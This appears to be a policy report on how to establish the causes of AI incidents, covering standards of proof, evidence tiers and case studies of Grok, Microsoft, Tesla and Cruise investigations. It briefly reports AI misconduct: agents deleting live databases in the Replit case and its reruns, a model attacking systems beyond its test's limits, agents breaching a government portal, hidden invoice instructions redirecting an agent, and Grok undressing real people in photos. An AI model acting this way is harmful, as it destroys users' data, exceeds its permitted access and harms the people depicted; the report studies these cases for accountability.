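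It is also unclear whether reading a transcript can establish a cause. Researchers commonly define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that many of them ask an AI model to guess that step from the log instead of correcting it and running the system again. An investigator who used such a tool in a dispute could offer only an informed opinion about the cause, because nobody would have tested whether correcting the step changed the outcome.

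Actually rerunning the task leaves a different ambiguity. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis if acting on it prevents the failure, but warns that the step whose correction prevents a failure may not be its earliest cause. Suppose that one company's agent copies a wrong price at step 12, and another company's agent approves the order at step 40 without checking it. Correcting either step would have prevented the loss, so each company will naturally blame the other.

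### Two disputes over Grok

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gave off-topic replies about "white genocide". xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions for Grok's account on the social network X, and said the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions from then on, but did not name the person responsible.

Outsiders could check part of this account. The replies were public, and many went to people who had asked about something else, so the users' requests were not the common factor. This suggests the cause was something the conversations shared, such as the system instructions. A researcher with access to the same model could add an instruction about South Africa and see whether similar replies followed. The result could show that such a change was enough to cause the behaviour, but not that someone at xAI had made it.

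No rerun could test whether "unauthorised" is accurate, because that depends on who had permission to do what. The evidence would be in xAI's access records and internal rules. Even if the description is accurate, xAI had a review process that one person could get round, which is a failure by the operator.

The second dispute began around New Year 2026, when people on X were asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. X stressed the users' conduct and warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The developer, xAI, and the operator, X, already belonged to the same group, so they had little reason to blame each other.

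Regulators focused on the design. On 12 January Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act, including the duty to assess risks before making significant changes to its service. Two weeks later the European Commission opened proceedings on whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. Both regulators were announcing suspicions, not findings.

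The two positions are compatible as accounts of what caused the images. There would have been far fewer images if Grok had refused to undress real people, and hardly any if nobody had asked it to. The clerk's vague request and the live database combined in the same way. In mid-January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. Comparing the share of such requests that succeeded before and after the measures would show how much the design had contributed, but not whether X should have acted earlier.

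An investigator also needs a rule about what each party was supposed to do before calling one necessary factor *the* cause. The users caused the images if people are responsible for whatever they ask a tool to make, but the feature's design caused them if a company must guard against foreseeable misuse before release. A legal system can adopt both rules at once. In the hacking tests, if evaluators must assume that a model will attack anything it can reach, the failure was leaving real people within reach. The failure was in Mythos 5 if developers must supply models that respect the limits of a task. Investigators can't use reruns to choose between these rules, which have to come from law, contracts or professional standards.

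## How much proof a finding needs

Even a good investigation of an AI incident often ends with a judgement such as "the agent probably made this mistake by itself". Somebody then has to decide whether "probably" is enough to justify warning customers, suspending a model or accusing a government. Courts, accident investigators and intelligence agencies use different standards of proof, largely because a wrong finding has different consequences in each setting.

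| Standard | Who uses it, and for what | What it requires | What a wrong finding costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable cause (criminal law) | US grand juries, to bring charges | A fair probability that the accused committed the crime | An innocent person faces a trial |
| Balance of probabilities | Civil courts, to decide who pays | More likely than not | The wrong side bears the loss |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal courts, to convict | No reasonable doubt about guilt | An innocent person may go to prison |
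| Probable cause (accident investigation) | Bodies such as the NTSB, to prevent more accidents | The best-supported explanation, with no fixed percentage | Companies fix the wrong thing and the accident happens again |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | Intelligence agencies, to advise officials | Varies between agencies | Officials punish the wrong party, or do nothing |

The courts' standards roughly follow from the costs of error. Suppose that acting on a false accusation costs A, and failing to act on a true one costs B. If the accusation has a probability *p* of being true, acting is the better bet when (1 − *p*) × A is less than *p* × B, which means when:

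*p* > A ÷ (A + B)

A civil court treats wrongly holding someone liable and wrongly clearing them as about equally bad, so its threshold is 50%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. Criminal courts don't use percentages, but the formula shows why a higher standard isn't always better. Raising the standard protects more innocent people but leaves more victims without a remedy.

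"Probable cause" means something very different in an NTSB accident investigation than it does before a grand jury. The NTSB doesn't assign liability, so it can name the most likely cause of an accident without meeting a court's standard of proof.

An accident investigator can also do harm by being too cautious. In March 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. In its first report, in 1992, the NTSB could not decide whether the cause was a fault in the controls or violent wind. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. The board eventually concluded that in both crashes the rudder had most likely moved the opposite way to the pilots' command. The evidence may have been too thin in 1992 to settle on a cause, but airlines kept flying planes with the defective part.

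### The language of US intelligence

Intelligence analysts often have to advise officials before the evidence is complete. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, tells US analysts which words to use for which probabilities. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies.)

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
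|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level is a separate judgement of how good the basis for the estimate is. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance, while someone who knows the coin only from an unreliable informant might give the same odds with low confidence. To keep readers from confusing the two, ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. It also requires them to assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, to say what new evidence would change their minds.

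According to a 2019 paper from NIU, the US intelligence agencies' own university, the directive had never defined low, moderate and high confidence. Agencies therefore wrote their own criteria. All gave the most weight to source quality, but some also considered the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. Many intelligence reports seemed to use "moderate" by default. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, thinks analysts seldom consult the probability scale.

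In a 2018 guide, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence defined three levels of confidence for attributing cyberattacks, which Eichensehr (2020) reports in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*. High confidence requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence requires clear and convincing evidence, with only circumstantial cases for alternatives. Low confidence requires more than half of the evidence to point one way, but with significant gaps. Eichensehr, a law professor, cautions that analysts may not mean the same by these phrases as judges do, and no court reviews their assessments.

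AI developers have borrowed this vocabulary without defining it. Anthropic attributed the copying of its models to three Chinese labs with "high confidence", but readers can't tell whether that meant a criminal court's standard of proof or something much weaker.

### What one log is worth

An investigator can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a conclusion. In the case of the wholesaler's deleted orders, suppose the investigator at first considers two explanations equally likely: the clerk bypassed the agent's safeguards, or the agent made an error by itself.

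The log contains no recognised bypass attempts. The probability of such a log is 0.8 if the agent erred and 0.1 if the clerk bypassed the safeguards. The second probability is above zero because he might have used wording that nobody recognised as an attempt.

| | Clerk's bypass | Agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a clean log | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The two multiplied | 0.05 | 0.40 |

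The probability that the agent erred is now 0.40 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40), or 89%.

This assumes that the log is reliable. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that it isn't, and that an unreliable log would look clean half the time under either explanation. The probabilities of a clean log become:

- clerk's bypass: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22
- agent's error: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

Because the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability that the agent erred is 0.71 ÷ (0.22 + 0.71), or 76%. In the intelligence agencies' terms, the finding has dropped from "very likely" to "likely". It would still be enough to decide a civil case if there were no other evidence.

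A fault in a log can favor one account of the incident. If the clerk could have deleted entries, an unreliable log would look clean more often after a bypass, say 90% of the time, and the probability of the agent's error would fall to 68%. If the wholesaler holds a fingerprint of the log from that evening and it matches, the investigator might cut the chance that the log is unreliable from 30% to 5%. If we again assume that any fault is neutral, the probability of the agent's error then rises to 87%. Checking a log can therefore help more than collecting another one of the same quality.

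The investigator's initial estimate matters at least as much. Starting with a 20% probability of agent error would lead to 45% instead of 76%, given the same log and the same doubts about it. The calculation also leaves out any third explanation. Hidden instructions in a supplier's invoice would also produce a log with no bypass attempts by the clerk, so including that possibility would lower the 76%.

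The example also helps explain why the agencies' two scales are hard to keep separate. The 76% already includes the doubt about the log, so an investigator who also reported only "moderate confidence" because of that doubt would be counting it twice. NIU similarly complained that the factors that determine a probability also determine the confidence in it.

### Standards proposed for AI incidents

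*HANSARD*, the design for recording what teams of agents do, proposes four tiers of evidence, and limits what an investigator may claim at each.

| Tier | Evidence | What an investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story that fits the records | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A sealed record from one source, with proof that nobody altered it or left out entries | What the system recorded, and advice on repairs |
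| E2 | The same, plus reruns in which the harm depends on the suspected cause | What caused the harm |
| E3 | The same, confirmed by independent records from separate organisations | Which person or organisation the agent was acting for |

Under these rules, the wholesaler's log could not support a finding of cause, even at 89%, because nobody has tested whether removing the supposed cause would have prevented the deletion. According to the design, E1 evidence is easy to gather and will be the most common kind, and using it to name a culprit leads to confident but wrong attributions.

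If nobody set up sealed recording before the incident, every finding also stays at E0, however careful the investigation. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), the EU's code of practice similarly acknowledges that a company can't reconstruct an incident only in retrospect. That is a good argument for better recording, but the E0 rule seems too strict for judging incidents that have already happened. OpenAI and Hugging Face held separate records that matched, which most people would call strong evidence. Under *HANSARD*, their findings would still count as a hypothesis unless the companies had sealed their records in the required way.

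Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can support a legal finding about an event only if it shows what legal category the event belongs to and how it relates to other events. For example, one agent might read confidential deal documents and another might send a message to a trading desk, both with permission. A log that lists these actions can't show whether confidential information reached the traders unless it also records where the message's contents came from and which material was confidential.

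Such a log is about equally likely whether or not the information leaked, so it hardly changes the odds that a leak occurred, and more entries of the same type wouldn't help. Janssen claims only that these two features are necessary; a record could have both and still be false. He has designed an experiment to test whether experts do better with the richer records, but has not yet published results.

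Wang and colleagues apply a statistical standard to public reports of agent incidents. They rebuild an incident offline in two matching versions, one with the reported cause and one without it, and run current AI models on both. They call the report "supported" if harm is more common with the cause by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce, "suggestive" if the harm recurs but falls short of that margin, and "not reproduced" if it never recurs. In their reconstruction of the Replit case, models deleted the live data in about half of the runs when the tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 runs when the tests used a temporary one.

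A "supported" grade shows that the alleged cause can produce the harm in today's models, but it doesn't prove that this cause produced the harm in the original incident, which involved a different model and records that the researchers could not see. As with jailbreaks, failing to reproduce the harm in a few runs is weak evidence that it can't happen.

### The Berkeley Protocol

Human rights investigators have a more developed standard for evidence they find online. The *Berkeley Protocol*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published in 2022 with the University of California, Berkeley, covers public material such as videos, posts and satellite images. It sets out six stages: searching, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis.

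When investigators collect a web page, they should save its address, source code, images and any metadata, along with the time and the name of the person who captured it. They should also calculate a hash of the saved material so that anyone can detect a later change. They should verify the source, the file's technical features and the content. For a video of an air strike, this might mean tracing the first upload, looking for signs of editing and comparing the buildings with satellite images. Under the Protocol, investigators should also develop several working hypotheses instead of favouring one.

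Much of this would work for public evidence about AI. In the dispute over Grok's edited photographs, for example, an investigator could preserve the user's request and Grok's reply together, before anyone deleted either. A screenshot alone is poor evidence because it is easy to fake. The Protocol helps less with a developer's private logs, which an investigator can't collect from the open internet.

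The Berkeley Protocol doesn't set a single threshold for proof. AFCEA's *The Berkeley Protocol* explains that investigators have to identify the purpose of their work at the outset, because a criminal trial and a civil case need different amounts of evidence. A UN inquiry may need only reasonable grounds to believe something, the standard the OPCW's investigators used in Syria. If investigators collect the material properly, all of these bodies can use it later.

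### Evidence that others can check

Eichensehr argues that international law should require a government that publicly accuses another state of a cyberattack to publish enough evidence for others to check the accusation. Outsiders could repeat the analysis from the published evidence, or combine that evidence with what they already know. She compares the standard to a "verifiable preponderance", meaning that the evidence makes the accusation more likely than not and that others can test it. The FBI's first statement on the Sony hack would probably not have met this standard.

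The governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands had all said that international law does not require them to publish evidence, and that doing so is a policy choice. Eichensehr agrees with them about current law, at least for attacks less serious than an armed attack. A practice becomes customary international law only if states follow it because they believe the law obliges them to. These governments often publish some evidence, but they keep the practice from becoming law by denying any obligation.

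She thinks this is shortsighted. Suppose one state falsely blames another for a power cut and publishes no evidence. The accused state has nothing to rebut, and the accuser may later cite the supposed attack as proof that states treat power grids as legitimate targets. Unsupported accusations also tend to persuade only allies. In February 2020 the Czech foreign ministry endorsed the claim that Russia had attacked Georgian computers, while acknowledging that it didn't have the primary forensic evidence.

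Governments' most obvious objection is that publishing evidence can expose intelligence sources. Eichensehr replies that detailed indictments and security companies' reports show how much governments can often publish safely, and that a government that can't meet the standard is free to stay silent. She accepts that governments might make fewer accusations as a result. Her rule would also leave a large loophole, because a government could charge an individual hacker without naming the state behind him.

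Accusations about AI incidents can be hard to check because the accuser may be the only one with the evidence. Mandiant's report on Chinese army hackers, which Eichensehr considers the gold standard, included technical details that other companies could compare with their own records. A developer that accuses a lab of copying its model could publish the addresses of the accounts' resellers and when traffic was heaviest. Resellers and other developers could check these details against their own logs, but the accused lab would also learn how the developer had caught it.

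### Whether the standard should rise with the consequence

The formula for weighing errors suggests that more drastic actions usually need stronger proof. The figures below for how bad each error would be are invented, and only their relative sizes within a row matter.

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly failing to act | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning users | 1 | 9 | 10% |
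| Short suspension of a model | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Sanction on a company | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Public accusation against a state | 9 | 1 | 90% |

With these costs, a finding at 76% would justify a warning or a suspension but not a sanction.

The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2007 genocide case, requiring "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was so grave. But Eichensehr objects that a sliding scale gives little guidance for the vast majority of cyberattacks, which are far less serious.

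US law doesn't follow the scale consistently. The Treasury needs only a "reasonable basis" to impose sanctions, and courts rarely second-guess it. The Treasury can therefore freeze a foreign company's American assets on weaker evidence than a court would need to order the company to pay an invoice.

It seems better to base the standard of proof on how severe the response would be and how easily officials could reverse it than on the gravity of the incident. A graver incident makes both a false accusation and inaction worse, so it could justify either a higher or a lower standard. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by legal experts on how international law applies to cyber operations, recommends more evidence for graver breaches but notes that victims of severe attacks may be less able to produce it.

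### Acting early on weak evidence

Early action is easiest to justify when the steps take little effort and can be reversed. An order to preserve logs should need almost no proof of fault, because it creates little work for the company and prevents a permanent loss of evidence. A private warning lets other customers check their own systems, and their replies may show whether the suspicion was right. The EU AI Act similarly requires a developer to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system or a "reasonable likelihood" of one.

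Suspending a model is harder to justify, because it also hurts customers who did nothing wrong. But if thousands of people could soon copy a serious attack, a suspension that waits for proof might come too late to stop them.

Weak evidence also leads people to blame the wrong culprit. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into Defense Department networks. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California, helped by a young Israeli. Eichensehr's *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* points out that international law allows countermeasures only against the state responsible, so retaliating against the wrong state could be illegal.

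An early public accusation is hard to take back, and officials who make one have a reason to interpret later evidence as supporting it. A low threshold for suspensions would also tempt companies to report minor flaws in their rivals' models.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the June 2026 order against Fable 5 "standardless". After the order, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposed public criteria for restricting a model. These would define which capabilities trigger a review and how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency instead of a bug to fix. They would also set a notice period and a way to appeal. The notice period is the weakest part, because an attacker could also use that time.

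Alternatively, officials could issue an order immediately on a reasonable suspicion, but it would expire after a few days. To extend it, they would have to show an independent reviewer that the danger was more likely than not to be real, and give the developer enough detail to test the claim.

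## Whether legal powers and independence change what is found

An independent reviewer helps only by finding something the company's own account left out or got wrong. Supporters of a standing investigator expect neutrality and legal powers to produce better findings. Too few AI incidents have had such an inquiry to test this, but three older cases from the technology industry offer some evidence. A government board without subpoena power examined a hack of Microsoft, the NTSB investigated a fatal Tesla crash, and the robotaxi company Cruise paid for a review of its own conduct while regulators ran separate inquiries.

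### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. They had stolen a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used the key to issue tokens, which prove that a user has logged in, so whoever held it could forge them. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the forged tokens open business and government mailboxes too.

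That September, Microsoft reported in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) that a system crash in April 2021 had left the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program. Staff had moved the dump to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs showing the theft, but it called this the most probable explanation and said its technical investigation had concluded.

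The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of officials and outside experts, loosely modelled on the NTSB. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that in November 2023 Microsoft told the Board it had realised, soon after publishing the explanation, that the explanation was inaccurate. Nobody had found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft left the post unchanged and told the Board that the errors were "not material". When the Board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the Board's report.

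The correction changed the status of the cause from probable to unknown. This mattered to customers because anyone who believed the original explanation had reason to believe that Microsoft had fixed the problem.

The Board never found out how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer, and was still investigating them nine months after it discovered the intrusion. The logs that might have settled the question didn't exist, so a subpoena for them would not have helped.

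The Board learned much more about why an old key could do so much damage. Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys by hand, stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage, and had no alert for keys that were too old. The Board also questioned Amazon, Google and Oracle, and concluded that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. An investigator working for Microsoft would have had trouble getting these competitors to explain their security. But the competitors also stood to gain from a comparison that made Microsoft look bad, and the report doesn't give readers enough detail to check it.

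Compulsory powers helped in this case, but the Board did not use them. Within a week of the State Department's first alert, the government had served legal process on the American company that rented the hackers a server and obtained a copy of the server's disk. The State Department later found another compromised account by analysing the server.

### The Board's limits and its end

Greene, a former member of the Cyber Safety Review Board who had led the drafting of the order that created it, describes its weaknesses in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025). The Board couldn't compel anyone to cooperate. Many members had ties to technology companies, so they often had to recuse themselves. Four of the 12 members who took part in the Microsoft review came from outside government, including executives at Verizon and a bank.

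The Department of Homeland Security, which housed the Board, asked Congress for subpoena powers, but Congress never granted them. The department's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have required a two-thirds vote for a subpoena and barred members from outside government from taking part. The Washington Times (2024) reported that many questions remained about giving such authority to investigators who worked full-time in the private sector.

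In January 2025 the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Board was then investigating how the Chinese group Salt Typhoon had hacked nine US telecommunications companies. The investigation was never finished. According to *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, the administration kept the order that had established the Board but appointed no new members, even after four senators asked it to. On 20 November 2026, after a week of unexplained technology outages, the cybersecurity commentator Paul Rosenzweig was still regretting the Board's absence in *Quo iisti CSRB?*

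Congress has proposals for a successor. One is the bipartisan bill that DiMolfetta reported in November. Another, which Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced in September, would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board's five members would serve fixed terms, could subpoena witnesses and would not assign legal fault (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). They could also examine near misses.

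Markey complained that the public was learning about AI-enabled attacks piecemeal. That week OpenAI confirmed that in June its agents had breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI had learned of the breach in August, and Australia's prime minister said the company reported it only on 10 September, to a general government inbox.

Markey's board would investigate attacks on federal systems or critical infrastructure. It would cover the Hugging Face intrusion only if a platform for AI models counts as critical infrastructure. The OECD's monitor contains two different answers to that question.

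### Tesla and the Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier near Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. The car was on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Tesla joined the NTSB's investigation as a party, which meant it would help gather the facts but not publish them.

Tesla began publishing its own account within a week. Fox Business' *Tesla, NTSB clash over fatal car crash probe* reported that Tesla blamed driver error in a blog post on 30 March. Tesla wrote that Huang had received several warnings to hold the wheel earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on it for the six seconds before the crash.

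On 12 April the NTSB announced that it had removed Tesla as a party. In a statement reproduced by Torque News, the board said that Tesla had released investigative information before the board had checked it, and that incomplete releases lead to wrong assumptions about the cause. Tesla said it had withdrawn. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, explained that Tesla did so to pre-empt its removal. Tesla also accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety and promised to complain to Congress, according to Fortune (2018).

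After Tesla lost its party status, the board said it still expected the company to cooperate with requests for data (AutoConnectedCar, 2018). Tesla also remained a party to two other crash investigations. The board had needed Tesla's help to decode the car's records, and its later reports used those records in detail.

The NTSB's preliminary report, in June 2018, included details that Tesla had left out, among them that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. The car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of the final minute. In the last three seconds, it had sped up from 62 to about 71 miles per hour without braking. Tesla's statement about the warnings was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that Huang ignored them just before the crash.

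In February 2020 the board found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane towards the barrier because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers had contributed to the crash. The car's data showed that Autopilot had steered towards the same spot on two earlier trips, and that Huang had corrected it within about two seconds each time.

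Tesla was right that Huang was inattentive, and that the crash was so severe partly because nobody had repaired a damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier. The board mainly added that Tesla's own design played a role. Tesla didn't have to act on that finding. The regulator that can demand recalls didn't get one over Autopilot's driver monitoring until December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars.

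### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived.

Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says that Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the whole video at the meeting.

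Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), commissioned a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which produced a 195-page report in January 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive. The lawyers collected about 205,000 documents, including emails and chat messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, according to software engineer Luu's notes on the report. They found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. Staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept regulators from seeing it clearly, and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

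The report harshly criticized Cruise's management, describing its approach to regulators as adversarial (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). But it did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators (SiliconANGLE, 2024, *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident*).

Quinn Emanuel never interviewed the regulators, so its explanation of what they saw at the meetings relied on the people accused of misleading them and on those people's messages. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith raised the further concern that Cruise and GM were both clients of the firm, and that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover GM's. METR's agreement with OpenAI similarly excluded some of the most awkward questions from METR's review.

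The engineering firm Exponent worked out why the car had moved. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. The car treated the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. Even with this evidence, the investigation couldn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen that evening, according to Fortune (2024).

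The DMV had the full video within two weeks, so regulators could learn about the dragging without either review. The reviews explained why the dragging happened and established how many people at Cruise knew about it, which regulators had not done publicly. Cruise did not publish the reviews entirely by choice. It acknowledged in a regulatory filing that a judge at California's Public Utilities Commission had ordered it to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to a motion to settle its case there.

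Cruise agreed to pay the commission $112,500 in a settlement approved in June 2024. In September it agreed to pay the federal highway safety agency $1.5 million for filing incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it kept to the agreement for three years.

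Prosecutors and Quinn Emanuel gave largely similar accounts of what Cruise employees had done but reached different conclusions about intent, partly because the criminal case was about a written report, while Quinn Emanuel also had to explain a series of meetings. A company may also admit to a charge to avoid the risk of a trial, so its admission is good evidence but not the same as a court's finding.

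### Comparing the investigations

| | Microsoft | Tesla | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Cyber Safety Review Board | NTSB | Quinn Emanuel and Exponent |
| Who chose it | Secretary of Homeland Security | The NTSB opened the case itself | Cruise and GM |
| Who paid | US government | US government | Cruise paid Quinn Emanuel |
| Powers | None to compel evidence | Subpoenas | None; relied on the client's cooperation |
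| Access to raw data | Mostly briefings and written answers from Microsoft | The wreckage, the car's records and phone data | Internal messages and documents, and data from the car |
| Control over publication | Department of Homeland Security | NTSB | Cruise, though a state judge ordered it to file the report |
| What changed in the known facts | The "probable" cause became unknown, and avoidable errors came to light | The warnings had come much earlier, and Tesla's driver monitoring had contributed | Why the car moved, and how many employees had known |

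Subpoena powers don't explain these results well. The Cyber Safety Review Board had none, yet it obtained the most embarrassing correction. Quinn Emanuel had none either, but it probably saw more of its client's internal messages than the Board saw of Microsoft's.

Independence seems to have made more difference to which questions the investigators asked. The Board criticised Microsoft's whole security culture, and the NTSB examined Tesla's design as well as the driver. Quinn Emanuel was frank about Cruise but left out GM's discussions and the general safety of Cruise's cars. Control over publication also mattered, because Microsoft had a strong reason to correct its post before the Board publicly reported the error.

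These three cases are thin evidence. They were included because they left detailed public records, and an independent inquiry that merely confirmed a company's story would attract less attention. The investigators also differed in expertise, funding and time, so nobody can isolate the effect of subpoenas.

What would have emerged without these investigations is also unknown. Microsoft was already considering an update in November 2023 and might have published one anyway. Huang's family sued Tesla, and their lawyers might have obtained the same car data in discovery. Outsiders can sometimes make progress without special access, as the security firm Wiz did when it showed that the key stolen from Microsoft could open more kinds of applications than the company had reported.

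Other companies may not cooperate as Microsoft did. Microsoft sells a great deal to the US government and had reason to keep the Board's goodwill. A small AI company, or one based abroad, might decline to answer.

### Whether compulsion makes companies less candid

Opponents of compulsory powers argue that people who fear punishment will write less down and let lawyers speak for them. Aviation has tested this argument longer than any other industry.

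In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it through United's confidential scheme, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

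The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a national reporting scheme. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator doesn't use the reports to punish people, except for crimes or accidents. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the regulator finds out about it some other way. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

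This scheme shows that people will report a lot when it is safe, but it is voluntary, so it is weak evidence about the effect of compulsion. Denmark is a better test because it changed its law in 2001 to make reporting by aviation staff compulsory, confidential and, in most cases, free of punishment. Its air traffic control service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Some of the increase must have come from publicity and staff reporting smaller problems. Still, it suggests that fear of punishment had discouraged reporting more than a legal duty to report would.

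NASA can keep a pilot or air traffic controller who reports a safety problem anonymous because there are thousands of them, but a report about an escaped frontier model would identify its developer almost immediately. Anonymity wouldn't protect AI developers, so they would need legal limits on how others could use the information.

Companies' behaviour during the Salt Typhoon hacks supports this. Greene recalls that some companies, including victims, worried that CISA would pass what they told it to the Cyber Safety Review Board. He found that they were more comfortable sharing sensitive information with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies. The Board's lack of subpoena power had not reassured them. They seem to have feared where their information would end up.

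The Cruise case shows that a duty to report may not be enough on its own. Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash, and its first report left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The duty gave prosecutors a basis for a charge a year later, but regulators didn't have the full facts when they needed them.

The DHS draft gave the Board subpoena power but protected companies that answered its requests voluntarily. Plaintiffs could not use a voluntary submission in court, and regulators could not take enforcement action against the company based solely on it. If the Board had to issue a subpoena, the company would lose those protections. The original emails and logs would remain available to courts in either case, so a company could not shield them by giving the Board copies.

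Greene similarly expects that investigators would rarely need to use a limited power to compel evidence, because companies would cooperate once they knew it existed. That is plausible for a company that would otherwise refuse outright. The power helps less when a company answers every question but leaves something out, because the investigator has to notice the gap before demanding the missing record.
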